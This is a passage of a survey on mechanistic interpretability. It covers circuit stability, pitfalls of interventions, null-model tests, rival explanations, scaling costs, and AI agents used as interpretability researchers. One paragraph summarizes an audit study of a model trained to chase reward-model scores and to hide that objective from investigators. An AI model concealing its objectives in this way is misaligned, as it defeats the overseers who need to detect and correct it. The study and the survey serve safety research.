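An attribution graph explains one answer to one prompt. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. The model may have many separate ways of choosing this word, or the transcoder may have split one feature into many.

Li and Subramani tested whether circuits carry over between prompts in six tasks, including addition, logic and school science questions. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they took the top 10% of units, then defined the task's circuit as the units that appeared in at least half of the examples. The results depended on the size of the units:

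| Unit | Median share of each example's circuit that the task circuit covers | Extra damage to a task from removing its own circuit instead of another task's |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Heads and MLP layers | 88.6% | 0.7 percentage points |
| Neurons | 3.9% | 29.4 percentage points |

Circuits made of attention heads and MLP layers were stable but revealed little about any one task, because most tasks used the same parts. In Llama 3.2 3B, all six circuits shared 14 MLP layers and three heads. Circuits made of neurons were specific to a task but changed from prompt to prompt. In early results from Gemma 2 2B, circuits made of SAE latents behaved much like neuron circuits, so learned features did not solve the problem.

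The figure for neurons is low partly because the cut-off, the top 10%, keeps more than 20,000 neurons per example, many of which probably have tiny effects. However, smaller circuits had the same weakness. The few neurons that did recur mattered a great deal, as the right-hand column shows. This fits with *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026), which traced how models come to represent concepts such as toxicity and sentiment. Its graphs differed from prompt to prompt, but the features that best predicted the concept appeared 6 to 21 times more often than random ones. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports an average overlap of 0.276 between graphs in the same category and 0.153 between graphs in different categories. Graphs for prompts of the same type therefore have some parts in common, but most of each graph is specific to its prompt.

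A practical response is to trace several phrasings of the same question and combine the results. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) does this for single facts. It discards features that push in opposite directions on different phrasings, then ranks the rest by two measures. One favors strong effects on any phrasing, and the other favors effects that recur across phrasings. On the first measure, a feature that scores 3 and 0 on two phrasings ranks above one that scores 1 and 1, while the second measure reverses that order. The second measure matters more to anyone looking for a general mechanism.

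Researchers can also try to avoid relying on prompts by reading the transcoder's weights, which are the same for every input. But because millions of features share one residual stream, almost every pair has some weight between them, including pairs that are never active together. Ameisen and colleagues removed many of these meaningless connections by emphasizing pairs that are often active together, but this also hides cases where one feature consistently keeps another inactive.

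### Many small effects

Even after pruning, a graph often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. Stricter pruning makes the graph easier to read, but the graph then explains less. A completeness score measures how much of the important nodes' input comes from something other than errors or pruned nodes. For one made-up acronym, the score fell from 0.87 with 236 nodes to 0.58 with 27. Nearly every prompt that Lindsey and colleagues studied also involved several mechanisms working in parallel, so a single chain of arrows usually leaves some of them out.

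Language models can do some of the work of reading attribution graphs. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) describes a pipeline that annotated 1,000 graphs of Gemma 2 2B and had GPT-5.4 rate how interesting they were. The researchers then looked at ten of the graphs and found two worth presenting. In one, features for rivers were active before the model completed the name "North Fork", although the prompt mentioned only a highway. Automation helps with searching, but it can't reduce a long list of small effects to a short explanation if none exists.

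### Addition in small and large networks

In a few small networks, a short explanation does exist. The best-known cases involve modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock: on a 12-hour clock, 8 + 7 = 3. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113 and recovered the algorithm it had learned. The network represents each number a as an angle wa on a circle, through its cosine and sine. It then finds the angle of the sum with identities from school trigonometry, such as

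cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

and scores each possible answer c by cos(w(a + b − c)), which is largest when c is correct. On one circle, a wrong answer right next to the correct one would score 0.998 against 1. The network therefore adds up the scores from five circles, each with a different value of w. Numbers that are neighbours on one circle are far apart on others, so only the correct answer scores highly on all five.

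In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) found that similar networks can learn a different method. Instead of adding the two angles, these networks average the two points on the circle. On a 12-hour clock, the midpoint of 7 and 8 lies in the direction of 7.5, and doubling that angle gives 15, or 3 o'clock. The method fails for opposite numbers such as 2 and 8, because their midpoint is the centre of the clock, which has no direction. Networks that use it need several circles to make up for this, and they are less confident about pairs that are nearly opposite on one of them. Researchers can use that pattern to tell the two methods apart, even when both networks give the right answers. Small changes to a network's design or starting weights could change which method it learned, and some networks used more than one at once. Researchers therefore can't assume that a correct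 account of one network's circuit applies to another, even if both networks learned the same task from the same data.

Addition in a language model is less tidy. For "36+59=", Ameisen and colleagues found one path in Claude 3.5 Haiku that works out the last digit and others that estimate the size of the sum. Features that act like entries in an addition table, such as "ends in 6 plus ends in 9", connect the inputs to the result. When they suppressed the features for numbers ending in 6, the model answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9 for the last digit while keeping the right tens digit. That fits the explanation, but by the same logic, suppressing the features for numbers ending in 9 should have given 92, since 6 + 6 ends in 2, and the model answered 91.

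## Checking whether an explanation is true

The account of how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds predicted the answer 92, so the actual answer, 91, counts against it. Tests should be able to count against an explanation in this way, but some are much easier for a false explanation to pass than others. The weakest test is only whether an explanation looks sensible, and the strongest is whether the same method finds the right explanation in a network where somebody already knows it.

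### Plausible patterns and lucky hits

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that several of the main interpretability methods produce plausible explanations even for networks with random weights. It compares this to a problem in neuroscience, shown by a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge the people's emotions. Their analysis, which followed common practice at the time, tested many spots in the salmon's brain without correcting for the number of tests, and found some that apparently responded to the task.

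Suppose a researcher tests 10,000 neurons for a link with deception, using a test that wrongly reports a link for 1% of unlinked neurons. Even if no neuron is linked to deception, the test will flag about 100. If 50 neurons are linked and the test catches 80% of them, it will flag about 140 neurons, of which only 40 are linked. The strongest of the 100 false hits may look convincing, especially if the paper shows only those.

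One remedy is a stricter threshold. An error rate of one in a million per neuron lowers the expected number of false hits to 0.01, but misses more real ones. Another is to test the 140 hits again on new text, which should leave about one false hit and 32 real ones.

Testing on new text is a simple case of prediction on held-out inputs, which are inputs that played no part in forming the explanation. Success shows that the pattern is not an accident of the sample. It doesn't show that the network uses the pattern or even learned it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes a probe that used the activations of a BERT model with random weights to predict whether film reviews were positive, and did better than chance on reviews it had not seen. A random network still passes on information about its input, so a probe can detect words that indicate sentiment even though the network has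 learned nothing about sentiment.

### Interventions that work by the wrong route

An intervention can rule out a unit that merely carries information without affecting the output. But changing an activation can also create an effect that the network never normally produces. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show this with a network that has one input x, three hidden units and one output y:

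h₁ = x, h₂ = 0, h₃ = x

y = 2h₂ + h₃

The output always equals the input. Unit h₁ has no connection to the output, and h₂ is connected to it but is always zero, so h₃ alone determines the output.

To patch a direction, a researcher measures how far two activations extend along it, then moves one along that direction until it extends as far as the other. In a run with x = 1, the hidden units are (1, 0, 1). Patching in h₃ from a run with x = 5 gives (1, 0, 5) and an output of 5, as expected. The researcher could instead patch the direction halfway between h₁ and h₂. The two runs differ by 4 on h₁ and not at all on h₂, and the patch splits this difference equally, adding 2 to each. The hidden units become (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This patch also produces the expected output, although neither h₁ nor h₂ contributes anything when the network runs normally.

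Makelov and colleagues found something similar in GPT-2 small, on the task of completing sentences such as the one about Mary and John. They used distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction to have a chosen effect when researchers patch it, to try to make the model score the wrong name above the right one. Patching one whole MLP layer slightly increased the right name's lead, but patching a single learned direction within that layer cut the lead by 46.7%. Part of that direction has no effect on the layer's output, because W₂ cancels it. Removing that part should have made no difference, but it shrank the cut to 13.5%. The effect of a direction in the residual stream fell much less, from 140.7% to 127.5%, where anything over 100% means that the model on average scores the wrong name higher.

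Several of the researchers behind DAS disagree with this interpretation. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) point out that the test of removing the ineffective part would also reject h₃, the one unit in the small network that everyone agrees is genuine. They calculate that patching what remains of h₃ gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, but this result depends on leaving the remainder shorter than the original direction. Rescaling it to length 1, as the patching formula assumes, restores the output to 5, but the same is true of the misleading direction. With or without this rescaling, the test fails to separate the two directions in this network, so Wu and colleagues are right not to treat it as decisive.

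They also object that patching the direction in GPT-2's MLP layer changed the model's answer only 4.2% of the time, which they would call a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues reply that several components usually contribute to the same task, so one that accounts for half of the preference matters even if patching it alone rarely changes the answer. The comparison with the whole layer seems more informative than either argument. If patching a layer does nothing useful but patching one direction inside it has a large effect, then either the rest of the layer normally cancels that effect or the patch has created it. Either way, it would be misleading to say that the model uses this layer to keep track of the names.

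Interventions often produce activations that would never occur naturally. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) proves that in simple cases this is bound to happen with enough patches. For example, suppose all natural activations lie within a distance of 1 from the origin. Copying the second coordinate of (0, 0.9) into (0.9, 0) gives (0.9, 0.9), which lies 1.27 away. The difference is harmless if it doesn't affect later layers, but misleading if it affects them in a way that happens to give the expected answer.

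### Comparison with a network that has learned nothing

A null model is a system that lacks the mechanism a researcher claims to have found, but otherwise resembles the real one as closely as possible. The usual choice is the same network with random weights. The researcher runs the whole analysis on many such networks and calculates

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) / (1 + number of random networks)

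If none of 20 random networks matches the trained one, p is 1/21, or just under 0.05. Some null models take less compute, such as shuffling the labels or randomising only the layer under study.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies this test to probes, using 100 random networks in each experiment. On the film reviews, probes on every layer of the trained BERT did much better than random guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on the random versions. For parts of speech, such as noun and verb, only probes on the middle layers did significantly better than those on the random versions. In a third experiment, probes estimated the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of a small Pythia model. The token vectors alone gave an R² of about 0.45, which fell to about 0.38 after the vectors had passed through random layers. The trained model's last layers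 did clearly better than that, so the model does add geographical information, but much of the information was already in the token vectors.

These results mean that probe accuracy can't show how much BERT's trained layers contributed unless the researcher subtracts the accuracy a probe reaches with random layers. BERT may still encode information about sentiment.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues ran the equivalent test on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025). They trained SAEs on Pythia models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of the same models with random weights. A language model then labelled a sample of latents, and a judge used each label to decide whether the words highlighted in a text had activated the latent. As a further control, they gave a trained model a new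 random vector for every token, so that even repetitions of the same word had unrelated inputs. Labels scored close to chance on this control, but they often scored about as well on the random networks as on the trained ones.

| Measure | Did it separate trained from random networks? |
| --- | --- |
| Label scores | Often not, although the gap was wider in small models |
| Accuracy of the SAE's reconstruction | Often not |
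| How many different tokens activate a latent | Yes: the variety grew from layer to layer only in trained networks |
| Effect of the reconstruction on the model's predictions | Not usable, because a random network's predictions are worthless anyway |

Random networks have plenty of latents that are easy to label correctly, such as one that responds only to the word "river". The text itself may be the reason. Suppose the input to a layer is x = Dz, where z is a long list with only a few nonzero entries. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z. The directions have changed, but the same few active features still describe the result, and an SAE can find them. Heap and colleagues also saw signs in small experiments that random layers can make activations sparser than their inputs, but leave open which effect matters more.

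The paper offers a partial defence of SAEs. A random network does perform a simple computation, and an SAE that finds single-word latents in it may be describing that computation correctly. The paper doesn't claim that SAEs find nothing more in trained networks. Two earlier comparisons were also more favourable to SAEs. Bricken and colleagues found that label scores separated trained one-layer networks from random ones, and another team found that SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones. The paper's result also doesn't affect evidence from steering, such as the Golden Gate Bridge latent, because a random network has no sensible behaviour to steer. It does undermine the practice of quoting a high average label score as evidence that an SAE has found what a network learned.

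Statistical testing and better methods are compatible, because a null model is a good way to find out whether a new method is better. Some researchers would still say that interpretability needs better methods, not more statistics. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* replies that many of the improvements so far, such as limiting how powerful a probe can be, are in effect statistical remedies.

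Beating a null model shows that the network learned something in training, but not that the explanation describes it correctly. For example, a latent for "red and round" would easily beat a random network even if it were labeled only "red".

### Rival explanations of the same network

An explanation can be better than chance and still be one of many that fit equally well. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the available evidence could single out one value for it. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether explanations of neural networks are identifiable in this sense, using networks small enough that they could list the candidate explanations.

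One network computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. It had two hidden layers of three neurons each. The researchers tried every possible circuit, deleting the rest of the network each time, and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to interpret each circuit's neurons as logic gates, such as AND and OR, that matched the neurons' activations. Each circuit had 536 such interpretations on average, for a total of more than 45,000 explanations.

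They also worked in the other direction, starting from an algorithm and searching for it in the network. Many algorithms compute XOR. One checks that at least one input is 1 and that the inputs aren't both 1, while another checks separately for "first but not second" and "second but not first". The researchers tested just two algorithms and found 159 places in the network that perfectly matched one or the other, including at least one match for each.

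Larger networks had more explanations. The median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, but only up to about four tasks. This offers some hope for language models, which use the same neurons for many tasks. But when Méloux and colleagues trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, its last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that worked.

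The problem might be less severe on tasks other than XOR. XOR has only four possible inputs, apart from some added noise, so there are few cases in which an explanation could fail. Requiring only that a circuit work in isolation is also a weak test. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a simple example of what a stronger test can do. A network copies its input X, which is 0 or 1, to two units, A and B, and outputs 1 if either of them is 1. With B switched off, the network still works, so A looks like a complete circuit. B looks like one too, because the network also works with A switched off. Preferring the smallest circuit doesn't help choose between them, because they are the same size.

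If the input is set to 0 and A is forced to 1, the network outputs 1, but someone who believed that B was the whole circuit would predict 0. Forcing B to 1 refutes the circuit that contains only A. Only the explanation with both units passes every test. But in a large network, nobody knows beforehand which interventions will distinguish rival explanations. The practical approach is to write down at least one serious rival and look for an input or intervention for which the two explanations predict different results, as researchers did when they used nearly opposite numbers to distinguish the two methods of modular addition.

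When the evidence can't distinguish between rival explanations, a researcher should report all of them. The variation between SAE runs calls for similar caution. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) found that only 30% of the latents in one large dictionary reappeared in another run.

Méloux and colleagues are open to the view that if two explanations of a network both let someone predict and control it, either may do. Physicists, for example, use two formulations of classical mechanics that describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions. This view is reasonable for someone steering a model on familiar inputs, but much less reassuring in a safety audit, because explanations that make the same predictions on every test so far may make different ones on the unusual input that causes harm.

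### When any algorithm fits any network

Causal abstraction is a stricter way to compare a network with an algorithm, because it checks their internal steps as well as their answers. Suppose a network is given two pairs of objects and must answer yes if both pairs match or neither does. One possible algorithm first works out whether the first pair matches and stores the result as a variable S. To test whether the network does the same, a researcher runs it on one input, replaces the part of its activation that supposedly holds S with the corresponding part from another input, and checks whether the network's answer is the one the algorithm would give after the same swap. The share of swaps where the two answers match is called the interchange intervention accuracy.

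The researcher first has to find the part of the activation that holds S. DAS usually does this by rotating the activation and treating a few of the rotated coordinates as S, which assumes that the network stores S along particular directions. Some features seem to be curved, so a researcher might want to allow more complicated maps than rotations.

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that the test is meaningless if there is no limit on the map. Any algorithm for a task then fits any network that performs the task, under fairly mild assumptions, mainly that each layer keeps enough information to identify the input and that, for every possible answer, each layer has some activation that produces it. A powerful enough map can recover the whole input, work out S itself, and choose an activation that leads to the required answer, so the researcher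 credits the network with computation done by the map.

The problem also appears in practice, even in networks that can't do the task. Sutter and colleagues tested an algorithm for the Mary and John task on Pythia models with random weights, using a neural network as the map, and reached an accuracy of 100%. When the map was a rotation instead, accuracy rose during training roughly as the model learned the task, as one would hope. But a rotation is the right choice only if the feature is linear, and a test that assumes this can't establish it. Rotations also sometimes scored higher than the model itself did on the task, so they too may be solving part of the task.

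*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) accepts the proof but not the conclusion that causal abstraction is empty. It proposes a minimal sense in which a network "implements" every such algorithm, but says that a good explanation has to do more, and in particular has to predict what happens with new kinds of input. For example, a child who really compares two relations should be able to do so with arrows after practising with shapes and faces.

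An experiment by Sutter and colleagues supports this idea. Their map was very accurate on new sentences containing names it had been trained on, but its accuracy was low on names it hadn't seen. So when a method is powerful, testing it on ordinary held-out examples isn't enough. The test inputs have to differ from the training inputs in some way that shouldn't matter if the explanation is true.

### Tests with known answers

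The most direct way to check a method is to try it on a network whose mechanism researchers already know. They can compile a short program into a transformer's weights, or train a network to contain a particular circuit, and then see whether the method recovers it. A method that fails this test deserves little trust on other networks. One that passes may still fail on them, because a mechanism that people designed may be much tidier than one that ordinary training produced.

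Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, get closer to realistic conditions by adding hidden pathways to four existing language models with up to 7 billion parameters. The pathways are inactive on every test prompt, so they don't change the model's behaviour, but an intervention that pushes activations outside their normal range can activate them. Liu and Chen can tell which successful interventions depended on the pathways by switching them off. They ran 1.4 million interventions, mostly on two tasks, choosing between "he" and "she" and choosing between "is" and "are".

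They first tried to spot the false successes by measuring how far each altered activation was from natural ones. They scored each measure by how often it ranked a false success as farther from natural than a genuine one, so guessing would score 0.5. On the pronoun task, two standard distance measures scored between 0.21 and 0.46. The false successes tended to look more natural than the genuine ones, so a researcher who used distance as a safeguard would have been misled.

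Liu and Chen's own method reruns the intervention while keeping every later neuron within the range it has in natural runs that give the same answer. If the effect mostly disappears, it probably depended on abnormal activity. The method scored 0.82 to 1.00 when the hidden pathway pushed individual neurons out of range. When each neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual, the score fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 on the three larger models. A more elaborate version helped in some of these cases, but not reliably.

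DAS was very good at finding the hidden pathways. When the pathways were of the more visible kinds, 81% to 100% of its successes on the pronoun task relied mainly on them. This supports Makelov and colleagues' warning that a method trained to produce an effect may find a shortcut. In the original models, without added pathways, the problem looked much rarer. At most 0.8% of successful interventions in GPT-2 and the Pythia models depended on neurons outside their normal range. The exception was Qwen2.5-7B, where the figure was about 30% on the "is" or "are" task, but only after Liu and Chen barred DAS from using the directions that the model seems to use. These checks would miss most cases where each neuron stays in range, so they limit how common the problem can be but don't establish how common it is.

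The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) compares methods on the same four tasks and five models. Mueller and colleagues (2025) report that attribution methods and trained masks found the best circuits. DAS was best at finding where a model stores a particular variable, while SAE latents did no better than the ordinary entries of an activation. Most of the models in MIB are normal language models with no known answer, so a method scores well mainly by having the right effect on behaviour. DAS trains for that effect, and Liu and Chen's results are a reason to treat its lead with some caution.

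Audits test whether people can find something they would care about in practice. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to do whatever it predicted reward models would score highly, and to hide this. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. Three found the hidden objective, while the fourth, which had no access to the model's weights or training data, did not. In the audits with natural language autoencoders, AI agents investigated a model with the same kind of flaw and succeeded far less often.

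Three of the four teams succeeded, which is encouraging, but the result doesn't show how much interpretability helped. The successful teams could search the training data and question the model as well as use an SAE. An objective that researchers train into a model on purpose may also be easier to find than one that nobody intended. Audits like this would be more informative if some of the models had nothing wrong with them, because they would then measure false alarms too.

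### Judging a published explanation

Not every paper has to pass all these tests. Exploratory work exists to suggest hypotheses, and it does no harm as long as it presents them as hypotheses. For a paper that claims to have explained something, it is worth asking:

1. How many units, layers, prompts and settings did the researchers try, and how did they choose the examples they show?
2. Did they test the explanation on inputs that differ from the original ones in some way that shouldn't matter?
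3. Did they change the model itself, and does the effect survive when they keep later neurons within their normal range?
4. What score does the same analysis give on a random network, or with shuffled labels?
5. Which rival explanation did they consider, and on what input or intervention would it give a different answer?
6. How powerful is the method? Could a probe, map or trained direction have done the work credited to the network?
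7. Has the method recovered a known answer in a similar network, and how often did it report something that wasn't there?
8. How much of the behaviour does the explanation leave out?

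## Extending the analysis to a whole large model

Most explanations so far cover one behaviour, one prompt or one small network. Explaining a whole large model means dealing with more units, more interactions between them, more inputs and longer computations. The effort required grows differently for each, so extra computing power helps much more with some than with others.

### Four kinds of growth

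Individual units are the easiest to analyze at scale. Qwen3-8B, a fairly small language model, has 36 layers of 12,288 MLP neurons, or 442,368 in total. For the *Neuron Persona Library*, a public website, researchers pushed each neuron's activation up and down while asking the model "Who are you?". They ran 884,736 tests and collected about 1.9 million replies, including retries with weaker pushes when replies were incoherent. In 34,220 of the tests, the model claimed to be someone or something other than an AI, such as a smallpox virus. A model with twice as many neurons would need twice as many tests.

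The same neurons form about 98 billion pairs. Each pair needs four tests, since each neuron can be turned up or down. If testing every neuron alone took one day, testing every pair would take about 1,200 years, and doubling the number of neurons would quadruple the work. Testing pairs may not be enough either, since the six Llama neurons that choose words after "an" turn out to be important only when several are switched off at once. Qwen3-8B has about 10³¹ possible groups of six. Researchers therefore use shortcuts, such as looking for neurons that often influence the same predictions, but these can miss some groups.

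The library's tests used only one question. A thousand questions would take 885 million tests, which is feasible but needs a lot of computation. A thousand is still a tiny sample, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ different prompts of ten tokens. Most of them are gibberish, but nobody can list in advance the ones that matter. The harmful behaviour that testingthewaters wants interpretability to anticipate may appear only in situations that nobody thought to test.

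The work also grows with the square of the input's length, because an attention head compares each token with every earlier one (Singh, 2026, *Not All Attention Is Equal*). Each head has about 500,000 pairs of positions in a text of 1,000 tokens, and about 8.2 billion in a text of 128,000 tokens, which several commercial systems accept. With some alternatives to attention, such as Mamba, the work grows only in proportion to length. Singh rates Mamba as harder to interpret, although the ratings are one person's and partly reflect a lack of tools.

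Many models also write out long reasoning before they answer. They produce one token per pass through the network, so 10,000 tokens of reasoning take 10,000 passes. An attribution graph covers the choice of a single token. Even 10,000 graphs would not show which choices mattered, because the model reads its earlier tokens on every pass, and an early choice can change everything it writes afterwards. To test whether a step mattered, a researcher has to change it and let the model write the rest again, probably many times, since models usually choose their words partly at random. The written reasoning suggests where to look, but it may omit things that influenced the answer.

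### How many neurons a token needs

Some of this growth would matter less if large models used only a few neurons at a time. The group inneratom-ai tested this on its 23 open models, with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. It counted how many neurons each model must keep per token for loss to rise by no more than 2.9%, the rise in the experiment by Tigges and colleagues.

In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5% with size, but the largest model has 36 times as many neurons as the smallest, so the number needed rose about twentyfold. It rose in the other dense families too:

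| Family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

Both sides of the argument over readable neurons can cite this study. The falling share is consistent with neurons having narrower functions in larger models, as Cammarata found in his image classifiers. Sceptics can reply that a full account of one token in the largest Gemma model would have to cover 286,000 activations. The study can't settle the argument because it counts the neurons that matter without testing whether anyone can read them. The count also depends on more than model size, since the smallest Granite model needs more neurons than the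 largest OLMo model.

The 2.9% limit may also be more lenient for large models. Text is partly unpredictable, so some loss is unavoidable. Suppose the unavoidable loss is 1.5. A 2.9% rise in total loss then increases the avoidable loss by about 6% for a small model with a loss of 3.0, but by about 12% for a large model with a loss of 2.0. If the limit corrected for this, the number of neurons needed would probably rise even faster.

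These numbers are far higher than the 100 or so neurons that Arora and colleagues found were enough to control subject–verb agreement. Their circuit only had to account for the model giving "have" a higher probability than "has", with the other neurons fixed at their averages. Predicting the next token in ordinary text also requires information about the topic, the style and everything else that narrows down the next word. So the amount of work depends heavily on whether a researcher wants to answer one question about the model's behavior at a token or account for all of it.

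### What a large dictionary costs

Neurons are already part of the model, but a learned dictionary has to be trained and stored separately. The largest one for Claude 3 Sonnet had 34 million latents for a single layer. Anthropic hasn't published that model's width, so take Qwen3-8B as an example, whose residual stream has 4,096 entries. Each latent needs one vector to read from the residual stream and another to write to it, so a dictionary of 34 million latents would have about 279 billion weights, more than 30 times as many as Qwen3-8B itself. At two bytes per weight, it would take up 557 gigabytes, and dictionaries for all 36 layers would take up 20 terabytes.

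The training data can take up even more space. The first dictionary of a tiny transformer was trained on activations from 8 billion tokens. Storing one layer's activations on that many tokens would take about 66 terabytes for Qwen3-8B. The Gemma Scope team, which trained over 400 dictionaries for the Gemma 2 models, reported storing more than 20 petabytes of activations. Training the dictionaries took about 15% as much compute as training Gemma 2 9B.

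A large company can afford this, and more efficient methods should reduce the cost. It is less certain how much larger dictionaries would help. The curve fitted to dictionaries for one layer of Gemma 2 9B implies that even a billion latents would leave 19% of the variance in activations unexplained. A dictionary of that size for Qwen3-8B would need about 16 terabytes per layer.

### How much of a model researchers understand

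Jacob Hilton was responding to Cammarata's essay when he estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models. He wrote that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture of the field, according to the news report *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026). Nanda called the work interesting but said it did not significantly change the big picture. Cammarata said that some people had taken his claims too far, and that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question.

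The size of 0.01% depends on whether one counts neurons or pairs of neurons. In Qwen3-8B, 0.01% of the neurons is 44, and a small team could study that many by hand. But 0.01% of the pairs is 9.8 million, far more than anyone has explained. Cammarata's estimate that 90% of neuron poles do mainly one thing doesn't contradict Hilton's estimate, because a researcher could understand every neuron alone and still know little about what they do together.

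Hilton probably has a demanding standard in mind. He is head of research at the Alignment Research Center, which, according to *Returning to ARC*, looks for mechanistic explanations of network behaviour that could reveal misalignment. By a standard like that, a figure of less than 0.01% is plausible, but it is an expert's judgement rather than a measurement.

A short explanation can cover many weights if they follow a pattern, so comparing the size of an explanation with the size of the model is a poor way to measure coverage. A few lines of trigonometry, for example, explain most of what the modular addition network does. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* argues that a model whose weights fill terabytes may be impossible to explain succinctly enough for people to grasp. An explanation 0.01% the size of a terabyte of weights would still be 100 megabytes,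 about as much text as a hundred long novels. Whether large models have enough patterns to allow a much shorter explanation is an empirical question, and the long lists of small effects in attribution graphs are a reason for doubt.

Another approach is to replace part of the model with the explained version and measure how much ability is left. Researchers often report the result as a percentage, which can be misleading. Suppose a model has a loss of 2.0, removing one layer's activations raises it to 10.0, and replacing them with an SAE's reconstruction instead gives a loss of 2.4. The SAE has recovered 95% of the difference, but a loss of 2.4 may be typical of a much weaker model.

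Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, therefore prefers to measure how much training compute a model would need to reach the same loss. He estimated that inserting one of the best SAEs then available usually reduced a language model to the level of one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute. Explaining a circuit can require SAEs at several layers, which may reduce performance further. Leo Gao agreed with the approach, while Nanda replied that it is usually hard to find the right curve for converting loss into compute. By a similar measure, the more recent decomposition of a small language model's weights performed about as well as the original model had after 12% of its training.

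Like any average, this measure can hide a failure on one rare behaviour. It would help to also report the share of randomly chosen prompts on which the explanation correctly predicts the effect of an intervention. Researchers should choose the prompts before they know which ones are easy to explain.

### AI agents as researchers

Researchers can now use AI agents for some of this work. These are language models that plan steps, run code and react to the results. Cammarata wants to run experiments "at agentic scale", and agents wrote the neuron descriptions that Tigges and colleagues tested. *NeuronScope* (2026) describes a group of agents that separates a neuron's meanings and revises each explanation after comparing it with the neuron's activations. These explanations matched the activations more closely than ones written in a single pass.

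*Mechanist* (2026) extends the idea to the whole research cycle. One agent proposes hypotheses based on earlier findings, and another tests them with a library of 32 interpretability methods. A third checks whether the results are reliable, and if they aren't, a fourth uses them to plan another round.

As with other methods, networks with known mechanisms give the clearest test of such agents. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 84 small transformers. Other researchers had made these networks by compiling short programs into transformers, then retraining the transformers so that their weights looked more natural. One network, for example, calculates the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". An MLP layer marks each "x", and an attention head averages the marks.

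Khan and colleagues told the agent which parts belonged to the circuit and gave it a few examples of inputs and outputs. For each part, the agent made some observations, guessed the part's role and designed an intervention to test the guess. If the test failed, it tried again. The results depended on the language model behind the agent:

| Measure | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3 Coder 30B |
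| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Parts given the right general role | 74% | 79% | 76% | 67% |
| Quality of detailed descriptions (0 to 1) | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
| Networks whose overall task it identified | 63% | 75% | 83% | 25% |
| Code that ran without errors | 52% | 93% | 80% | 62% |

One of the five general roles fitted 72 of the 163 parts, so always choosing it would have scored 44%. The agents did clearly better, though they often got the details wrong. The stronger models usually based their guesses on real observations. More of the failures came later, when an agent planned an incomplete test, wrote code that crashed, or never reached a conclusion. Claude Sonnet 4.6 correctly explained eight of the ten parts of a circuit that adds three numbers in Llama 3 8B, an ordinary language model.

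For ordinary models, researchers can usually compare their answers only with those that others have published. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, gave an agent six circuits from earlier papers. The agent made about 14 tool calls per component on average, and its explanations were competitive with the published ones. But a language model that received a fixed set of experimental results and answered in a single response did about as well.

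The published answers were also less reliable than they seemed. One paper had described an attention head in Pythia 160M as attending to the previous token, but the agent's experiments didn't consistently show this. When Haklay and colleagues checked 150 other texts, the previous token received the most attention only 42% of the time. The agent's language model, Claude Opus 4.1, also appeared to have memorised at least one of the published circuits, so it could give the right answer without working it out. As a partial remedy, Haklay and colleagues propose testing whether components with the same description can replace each other in the model.

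Agents also have trouble interpreting what they measure. *SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) tested ten agent set-ups on 20 tasks involving SAEs. The agents nearly matched experts at finding latents that respond to one concept and not to similar ones, but were far behind at using latents to steer a model's output. They could design good comparisons but often misread the results.

Even so, agents can help check interpretability research. In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) built one that compares the research with its code and data. Its judgements agreed with those of human judges more than 80% of the time, and it found 51 problems that human reviewers had missed.

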